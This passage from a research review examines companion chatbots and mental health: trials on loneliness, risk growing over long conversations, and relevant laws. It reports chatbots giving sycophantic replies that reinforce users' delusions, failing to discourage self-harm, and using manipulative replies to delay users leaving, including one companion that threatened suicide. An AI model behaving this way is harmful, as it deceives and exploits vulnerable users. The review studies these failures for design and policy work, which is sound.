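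The trial's often-cited findings on voice are less secure. The March 2025 version reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, and that these advantages faded with longer use. But voice increased the time people spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the randomisation. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. Designers should not assume that voice protects or harms users.

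A companion paper by Phang and colleagues describes the wider project and its methods for estimating time spent and automatically classifying emotional content. Using those classifiers, Fang and colleagues found that text conversations were more emotional than spoken ones, perhaps because people can type about private matters in public places. They also found a stronger link between long use and emotional dependence in people assigned impersonal topics than in those who chose their own. They cannot explain this difference, but suggest that some users may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions instead of comfort. If so, a safeguard that detects only emotional language would miss these users.

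Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks of the trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both declines.

### A companion app against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The effect of personal topics on emotional health in the larger British trial was about an eighth of that size.

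One difference was that, after one week and again after two, Replika users reported more desire for company, support and someone to talk to, though the gap had closed by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano read this as a greater wish to connect with other people. But the questions measure only what someone wants or needs "right now", so higher scores could also mean that the conversations left people feeling that they lacked company or support.

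People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. But how humanlike they found it was not linked to their scores on the social health scale. People's own accounts of how a chatbot has affected their social lives may therefore be a poor guide to what has changed.

Four weeks after the study, 62% of the word-game players who replied had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Most people do not seem to get hooked on a companion app when they try it because a researcher asked them to. People who seek one out may respond differently.

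### Relief during use and decline afterwards

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people stop using role-play companions. They recruited 102 adults who had already used such companions. For the study, they built a platform with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for seven days, then stayed away for seven. They rated their mood with emojis during each day's use and completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression scale, at the start, on day 7 and on day 14.

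The researchers divided participants by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety into a healthy group of 57, an anxious group of 12, a mildly distressed group of 10, and a more distressed group of 23 who scored high on all three. Mood tended to improve during each day's chats, but the anxious group's daily mood declined over the week. Depression scores fell in both distressed groups while they used the platform, then rose again in the mildly distressed group after the chats stopped.

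Deng and colleagues conclude that companions can give vulnerable people short-term relief that masks a longer decline, but the evidence is weak. People with unusually high depression scores tend to score lower the next time whatever they do, and the study had no comparison group to show how much of the initial fall was due to this. The later rise is based on ten people, and its reported statistics conflict. The test value of 1.05 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.29, well short of significance, but the printed *p*-value is 0.040.

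Even a real rise could mean either that the week of use had done damage or that the chats had helped and people got worse without them. A designer would discourage use in the first case and be careful about how access ends in the second.

### A year of companion use

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They lost 63% of the sample, mainly because most of the original participants had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot account for reasons for dropping out that they did not measure. They recorded the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero usage.

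People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and to use it more for companionship. But initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being. Zhang and colleagues emphasise an indirect link through time spent with other people. At follow-up, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others face to face, and each standard deviation of face-to-face time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a tiny loss of well-being by this route, about 0.02 standard deviations.

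The same follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being, so the order of events is unknown. For example, someone may use a chatbot more because they have lost friends. The "interaction intensity" score also combines how many minutes a day people use chatbots with how attached they are to them, including whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

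Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year, so they were better able to study whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* adds that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness, though the study was exploratory.

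### Who decided how much people used

Randomisation supports a causal conclusion only about the thing that researchers randomise. In most of these studies, that was not the amount of use.

| Study | What the researchers randomised | What people chose, or chance did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory | Whether a person had one session or a month of them |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, topic | Minutes a day |
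| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Time beyond ten minutes a day, and use after the study |
| Deng and colleagues | Nothing | Which characters to talk to; everyone had a week on and a week off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | All use |
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | All use |

When people choose how much they use a chatbot, heavy users differ from light users before the chatbot has any effect. Heavy use may deepen loneliness, loneliness may lead to heavy use (reverse causation), or a third event may cause both. Suppose the woman going through a divorce had joined the ChatGPT trial a week before her husband left. Her loneliness score on the first day would have been ordinary. By the fourth week, the separation would have made her lonelier and led her to talk to ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for her starting score would not have corrected for this.

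Users also bring expectations from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of companion apps talk once a week to a chatbot with no special persona. By the third week, how they saw it was converging with how they saw their own companions. Some of what looks like a product's effect may therefore be a habit that its users already had.

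Claims about who is most at risk are similarly uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions, but having a small network may itself lead people both to feel worse and to seek support.

Researchers would have to assign people different amounts of chatbot use to learn what effect the amount has. The closest experiment is by Chandra and colleagues, as summarised by Guingrich and Graziano. For five weeks, 89 people used a general chatbot socially and emotionally for at least ten minutes a day, as they had been encouraged to, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. Attachment to the chatbot rose in the first group, but dependence did not. Ten minutes a day is again a small amount, and no ethics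 board would readily let researchers assign distressed people to four hours a night. Researchers could more easily assign some heavy users to cut down.

### Compared with what?

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the effect of a chatbot depends on what the person would otherwise have done. The same conversation might be worse than an evening with a friend and better than an evening of brooding alone. A study that compares two chatbots cannot show whether either is harmful in this sense.

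Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which Tappin describes. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 daily for a week reported less loneliness on most days than people who did not. None of the experiments compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family, which critics fear it displaces. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas thinks chatbots for the loneliest groups, older people and young men, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

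Four weeks of using Therabot, a chatbot that experts fine-tuned for mental health treatment, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may itself make people worse. Therabot is also a treatment tool, so its results don't carry over to companion apps or ChatGPT. A longer study, summarised by Metko, found that a chatbot improved mood immediately, while contact with real people did more to reduce loneliness over time.

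Tappin's objection is sound, and it weakens any claim that chatbots are harmful overall. It matters less for many design decisions. A company deciding how warm to make its chatbot is choosing between versions of the same product, which is the comparison Kirk and colleagues made. But the objection applies fully to limits on use, because a deployer cannot know whether a limit helps users without knowing what they do once it stops them.

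### What a designer can assume about a threshold

None of these studies identifies a number of minutes or messages at which use becomes harmful. Fang and colleagues fitted straight lines to daily time, which cannot show a turning point, and their heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Zhang and colleagues asked about daily time, in bands up to "more than 3 hours", but combined the answers into their broader score. The one clear turning point, at λ = 0.5, concerns the chatbot's warmth, not the amount of use.

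For adults who talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, a designer can reasonably assume that a month of use has little effect on average health. The trials don't establish that short use is safe for everyone, because Deng and colleagues excluded people with serious mental health conditions and the larger trials were too small to detect rare harms. For people who talk for hours every day, there is no controlled evidence of either harm or safety. The available evidence is mostly individual cases and the chat logs of people who reported harm. None of these trials and surveys included children.

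A company that sets a fixed limit on minutes therefore has to justify it as a precaution on other grounds. The evidence on intensity is stronger, because researchers randomly assigned the model's warmth and the topic of conversation. Warm models and personal topics each made people more inclined to seek AI companionship without improving their health, and the signs of dependency were clearest when people discussed personal topics with a warm model. Setting the same time limit for a brisk assistant and an affectionate companion ignores emotional intensity, the best-supported difference between them.

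## Why risk can grow as a conversation lengthens

The 200th message of an emotional conversation may carry more risk than the second, even though no threshold for harmful use is known. The chatbot's replies can change as the conversation grows, and experiments on language models support this, though the effect is uneven. The user and chatbot can also strengthen a false belief by repeating it to each other. The evidence for this comes from simulations and from the logs of people who came to harm. Attachment can keep the user talking, which gives both processes more time. Experiments show that a chatbot can delay someone's departure by a minute or so, but nobody has shown that such delays add up to months of heavy use.

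### Earlier messages change later replies

Each time a user writes to a chatbot, the software feeds the language model as much of the conversation so far as will fit, and the model produces a reply that suits that text. The first reply depends on the developer's instructions and one message, but the 200th also depends on 199 earlier exchanges. If those are full of despair or talk of a secret mission, a similar reply will suit them. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that models behave most predictably on text that resembles their training data. Safety tests often use short simulated conversations, while real ones can last for days.

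OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gives the example of a chatbot that answers a first mention of suicide with a hotline number but breaks its own rules much later in the same exchange. The statement doesn't specify how often this happens or after how many messages. But OpenAI would find it hard to argue that such failures were unforeseeable after August 2025.

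*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 of the 19 users in the earlier study of delusional spirals. The researchers cut off each excerpt at one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and had another model judge it. They then repeated the test with earlier messages from the same conversation included. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

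Other behaviours changed less. For every 100 messages added, delusional replies became about four percentage points more common, replies that claimed a bond with the user became about six points more common, and replies that discouraged harm became about four points less common. Sycophancy and encouragement of harm showed no clear change. These estimates account for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so a long history seems to matter beyond the bad examples it contains.

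The main analysis leaves out excerpts that had too few earlier messages to add, so the short and long versions may not cover exactly the same conversations. The newer models were also given a history that they might never have produced themselves. Even so, they did better than the original chatbots on most measures. For example, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies in the main test, compared with 25.0% in the original logs.

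Models also differ in how they respond to a long conversation history. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models on a conversation about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they compared replies to the first message with replies after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored as the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as safer. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) objects that the comparison is less controlled because the script adapted as the conversation went on.

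### Drift in emotional conversations

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the models. They had three openly available models play 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded the activations each role produced. They subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The result is a direction in the model's activations along which they could measure how close the model was to the helpful assistant its developer trained.

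The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between these models and simulated users. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced of a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Alibaba's Qwen model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real".

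Lu and colleagues also replayed such conversations while keeping the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. Given the same user messages, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and, in another conversation, suggested that an isolated user connect with other people. This is experimental evidence that the internal drift contributes to the harmful replies, but it comes from a few case studies, and none of the models was a leading one even at the time of the study.

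However, length itself may not cause the drift. The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall along this direction much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said. A conversation may therefore become riskier because people disclose more as it goes on, and a very emotional first message could have a similar effect. Length and content could both contribute, since *DelusionEval* added hundreds of messages, while the conversations Lu and colleagues studied had at most 15 turns. But a safeguard that only counts messages would miss a short conversation that starts out intense.

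### How a chatbot and a user can reinforce a belief

Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the chatbot's habits and the user's. Suppose the woman going through a divorce starts to suspect that her sister is passing information to her husband's lawyer.

1. She mentions the suspicion to the chatbot.
2. The chatbot says her instincts make sense. Its developer trained it partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly.
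3. She takes this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider and becomes more certain.
4. Her next message treats the suspicion as a fact. That message becomes part of the model's input, and the reply builds on it.
5. She feels understood by the chatbot and avoids her sister, who could have told her that she was wrong.

Dohnány and colleagues compare this loop to *folie à deux*, in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. They expect the loop to be most dangerous for people who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and for people who are already isolated.

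In one simulation, researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. But the researchers had instructed the user copies to show different levels of paranoia and had given the chatbot copies one of six manners, some of which reinforced it. The simulation shows that two language models can increase each other's paranoia when one is told to act like a person, but it cannot show that people respond in the same way.

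### How much a chatbot's agreement is worth

Suppose the woman gives her suspicion a 5% chance of being true and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, agreeing with 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. Its agreement is then four times as likely if her suspicion is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, she should multiply the odds by four each time it agrees. The odds start at 1 to 19 and become 4 to 19, or about 17%, after one affirmation. The second column below continues this calculation.

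| Times the chatbot agrees | What she concludes, if she treats each reply as independent evidence | What she should conclude, if it flatters her 60% of the time | What she should conclude, if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 46% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 93% | 15% | 5% |

Agreement from a chatbot that always agrees is no evidence for an idea, because the chatbot would have said the same if the idea were false. The third column assumes that the chatbot agrees automatically 60% of the time and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 80% of the time. Four affirmations then justify only 15% confidence. Even that figure is too high, because it assumes the four replies are independent, although the chatbot wrote each later reply with the earlier ones in view. The woman's arithmetic is correct in every case, but she is mistaken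 about where the agreement comes from.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake more fully. An imaginary user starts out 50% sure of a claim and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and reports on one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will best support the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

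The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. The chatbot had no goal of persuading the user of anything. If chance evidence made the user lean slightly towards the false answer, she voiced it more often, and the chatbot then gave her more support for it.

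Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped, but the chatbot could still mislead the user by choosing facts that fit her beliefs. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation, spiralled much less often. But when it was sycophantic 10% to 50% of the time, they were still at higher risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to detect and the risk fell.

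The term "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title needs qualifying. The simulated users who had the highest rate of spiralling reasoned perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot was impartial. Warned users are a fairer test, and Bayes' rule limits the danger for them. If they start at 50% and their assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, they will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. That could still be many people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The simulation shows that sycophancy can produce spirals without irrationality or illness, but not that it produced the known cases.

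### Looking for the loop in real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested for the loop in the logs of the 19 harmed users. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones and how quickly that influence faded. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

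Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded by half in less than one chatbot turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest overall. Averaged over the conversations, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The accumulated effect of the user's messages raised those odds by only about a quarter.

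These results link the feedback loop to the changes in the model's replies. A sycophantic chatbot should stop supporting a false belief if the user expresses doubt about it, but one that mainly stays consistent with its own earlier messages may not. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

The statistics show which messages tend to follow which, but they don't establish cause. If a user and a chatbot spend an afternoon on a theory that the chatbot is conscious, delusional messages will cluster in that afternoon whether or not one message causes the next. An experiment could settle the question, but trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

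*AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, even when each reply seemed harmless on its own. Giving the model a score for how delusional the user's latest message was reduced or reversed the increase.

### Companions that delay a goodbye

Both of these processes take time, and a chatbot can prolong a conversation by making it harder for the user to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested how companion apps respond to a farewell. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, sent no manipulative replies.

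They then ran a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they had published in advance. The 1,161 participants, all US adults, talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to choose and send a farewell message. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
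|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says she needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play, and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that she has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

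All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. The reply that used a hint worked by making people curious, and anger led people to send more messages under all five. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people wrote back after a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one person who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too".

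The paper describes the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, but the most effective reply kept participants only 82 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did. The study also told participants when to say goodbye, so they were not leaving for their own reasons. Someone with a bus to catch might ignore the chatbot, and someone lonely at 2 am might stay much longer. The experiment shows that a single message can delay an exit, but not that it increases use over weeks.

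It is also weak evidence that attachment keeps people talking. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared a five-minute conversation with a 15-minute one. The hint worked equally well after both, even without a relationship. The researchers acknowledge that months of intimacy might make appeals to guilt more powerful, but they did not test this.

Companies cannot rely on annoyed customers to warn them about the most effective tactic, the hint. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated the app. The clinging and coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The hint had neither effect, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

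### Relationships that are hard to end

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied much longer attachments. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care, and pushed to make the relationship more intense. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

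A request for care may keep a user in the conversation in a different way from a hint of gossip, because it gives the user a duty. It also makes logging off a decision to abandon someone. But Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is. Chen and Hiniker describe companions as designed to hold on to users. The chat histories show companions doing this, but a model could have learned it from romantic fiction without anyone at the company intending it.

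The trial by Kirk and colleagues is still the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's warmth increases attachment, and conversations in the harmed users' logs tended to run longer after romantic messages. Neither finding shows that attachment causes people to spend more time with a chatbot, or that the extra time worsens delusions. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose such a cycle, in which everyday use builds trust, trust leads to personal disclosure, and isolation and lost sleep make the user more vulnerable to the chatbot's agreement. There is some evidence for several of these steps, but the sequence as a whole is conjecture.

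### What a new conversation resets

Ending long conversations and having users start again would reduce only the part of the risk that comes from the model's input. A new conversation removes the earlier messages from that input, unless a memory feature carries some of them over, and *DelusionEval* did not test such features. But the user still has the same beliefs and attachment. The woman who is 93% sure of her sister's betrayal would open the new conversation by stating it as a fact.

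Starting a new conversation can also remove information the chatbot needs to respond safely. OpenAI said in the same 2025 statement that it was working on safeguards that carry over between conversations, so that ChatGPT can still respond appropriately to someone who expressed suicidal intent in an earlier chat. Without them, if a person writes about suicide one day and asks for help giving away their possessions the next, the chatbot may list charities without addressing the risk of suicide.

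## Establishing what the law requires

Since 2025, China and several US states have adopted rules for companion chatbots. Most apply to a single long session or a crisis, and none limits how much an adult may use a chatbot over weeks or months. The general law on negligence and defective products also applies, and families' lawsuits are testing how far it reaches. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

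| Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | Required action | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (July 2026) | Providers of continuing emotional interaction | Every two hours of continuous use; signs of excessive dependence; clear danger to life | Reminder to watch the time; prominent notice that the content is AI-generated; intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | Regulators can stop the service and fine up to 200,000 yuan |
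| California: SB 243 (January 2026) | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | Every three hours, for known minors; suicidal thoughts at any age | Break reminder and notice that the chatbot is not human; referral to crisis services | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California: SB 1119, Adam's Law (signed September 2026) | Companion chatbot operators | Use by a minor; detected threat of self-harm | Time limits and mental health resources; alert to parents | Liability for failing to act |
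| New York: companion law (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Start of use and every three hours; suicidal thoughts | Notice that the companion is not human; referral to crisis services | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington: HB 2225 (January 2027) | Companion chatbot operators | Start of use and every three hours, or every hour for minors; suicidal thoughts | Notice that the chatbot is not human; referral to crisis services | Attorney general and private suits under consumer protection law |
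| EU: AI Act | Providers of AI that talks to people | Any interaction; manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Disclosure that it is AI; outright ban on the manipulation | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices |
| UK: Online Safety Act 2023 | Services that let users share content or search | Illegal content; content harmful to children | Risk assessment and safety measures | Ofcom; up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
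| Australia: online safety code (2026) | Services that could generate restricted material, including chatbots | Risk of self-harm, violent or sexual material | Risk assessment, then age checks or content safeguards | eSafety Commissioner; nearly A$50 million |

### China's rules on dependence

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services have the widest reach. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they provide such interaction.

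Article 18 contains two duties. After every two hours of continuous use, a provider must remind the user to watch the time, and this applies to all users. If the provider finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted, it must also display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents both duties as applying when a user shows signs of dependence, which would excuse a provider from reminding most users. The full text does not support that reading, and Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also describes the two-hour reminder as applying to everyone.

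The woman going through a divorce who writes from 11 pm to 2 am would get one reminder, at 1 am, and could carry on. If she took a break every 110 minutes, she might never get one, however many hours she spent with the chatbot that month. The Measures do not define how long a pause must last to end "continuous use", so each provider has to decide when a session ends.

Article 10 requires a provider to be capable of warning users about overdependence, so a provider can't avoid the duty on dependence by not looking for it. The same article forbids a provider from making it a goal of its service to replace social contact or induce addiction. Article 8 bans excessive catering to users that leads to emotional dependence and damages their real relationships. Article 19 requires a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, which rules out the delaying replies that De Freitas and colleagues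 found in companion apps.

The crisis duties also go beyond a hotline number and require providers to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details where necessary, and to contact that person if a user of any age is in clear danger of suicide. The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other emotional services. Providers must offer a minor mode with time limits, reminders of reality and safety alerts for parents.

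The fines are small for a large company. A serious violation carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and one that harms someone's life or health carries a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for emotional dependence.

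### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as any system that responds in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law covers ChatGPT because people also use it for other things. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is unclear whether its law covers ChatGPT.

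California's three-hour break reminder applies only to users whom the operator knows to be minors. An operator that never checks ages will know of few minors. Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, closes much of this gap. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An operator that chose the second option would have to impose the law's time limits on adults too.

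Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the new law also requires safety plans, built-in mental health resources, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. According to Particle News' *California bill to police AI chatbots for kids clears first Senate panel*, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were among the opponents in spring 2026 who considered the proposals too broad.

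From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress, because more people use the product, or because the detector has become oversensitive. Regulators will not be able to tell which without the number of users and some measure of the detector's accuracy.

New York's notice informs users that they are not talking to a human. Unlike China's reminder, it does not suggest that they stop. New York's statute leaves enforcement to the attorney general, although Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under both it and California's SB 243. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out SB 243 for the damages that private suits could bring.

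Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security notes that both restrict some manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. Chen and Hiniker's interviews described companion chatbots using similar tactics on young adults, whom these provisions would not protect.

An operator that meets these requirements can still lose a lawsuit, because SB 243 expressly leaves the operator's duties under other laws in place. If a company violates a safety law, a California court may presume it was negligent, provided the violation caused the harm and the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person.

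### Federal law, Europe and Australia

The United States has no federal statute on companion chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to young people. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

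The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but sets no time limits or reminders. Its ban on manipulation could matter more. The Act prohibits using purposefully manipulative techniques that distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. Its recitals, which guide how courts read it, mention harm that builds up over time. A regulator would still have to show that a chatbot's manner distorted a user's behaviour, and a warm tone alone would probably not be enough.

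New EU rules on product liability may have a greater effect on damages claims. Member states must apply them to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product and allow compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

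The UK's Online Safety Act deals mainly with search engines and content that users share, so it largely doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot that has no search or sharing features. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would cover encouragement of suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not emotional reliance.

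Australia's code also starts from harmful content. Services with a high risk of generating restricted material must check users' ages, while those with a medium risk can choose between age checks and safeguards on content. Fraser and colleagues consider it the best-balanced of the systems they compare, because industry drafts the rules and a regulator enforces them. The code requires staff responsible for safety, a complaints process and annual reports. But it contains few measures on harmful relationships with chatbots and nothing on how long people use them.

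### Negligence and product liability

Families in the United States usually sue under both negligence and product liability. To show negligence, for example, they might argue that the company did nothing even though it had data showing a teenager's growing use and repeated mentions of suicide.

In a strict product liability claim, a family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A family can also argue that the company failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about.

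The trial by Kirk and colleagues could help a family under the second test, because warmer models increased attachment without improving health. It could also help the company, because those models did not worsen average health either.

Product liability law developed around things like cars and ladders, so companies dispute whether it applies to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, a missing age check would be a design issue, but a cruel sentence is harder to classify because it is an expression that results from design decisions. Character.AI also argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, which Conway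 was not prepared to accept at that stage.

The California Governor's Office (2025) announced a law that prevents companies from escaping liability by claiming that an AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

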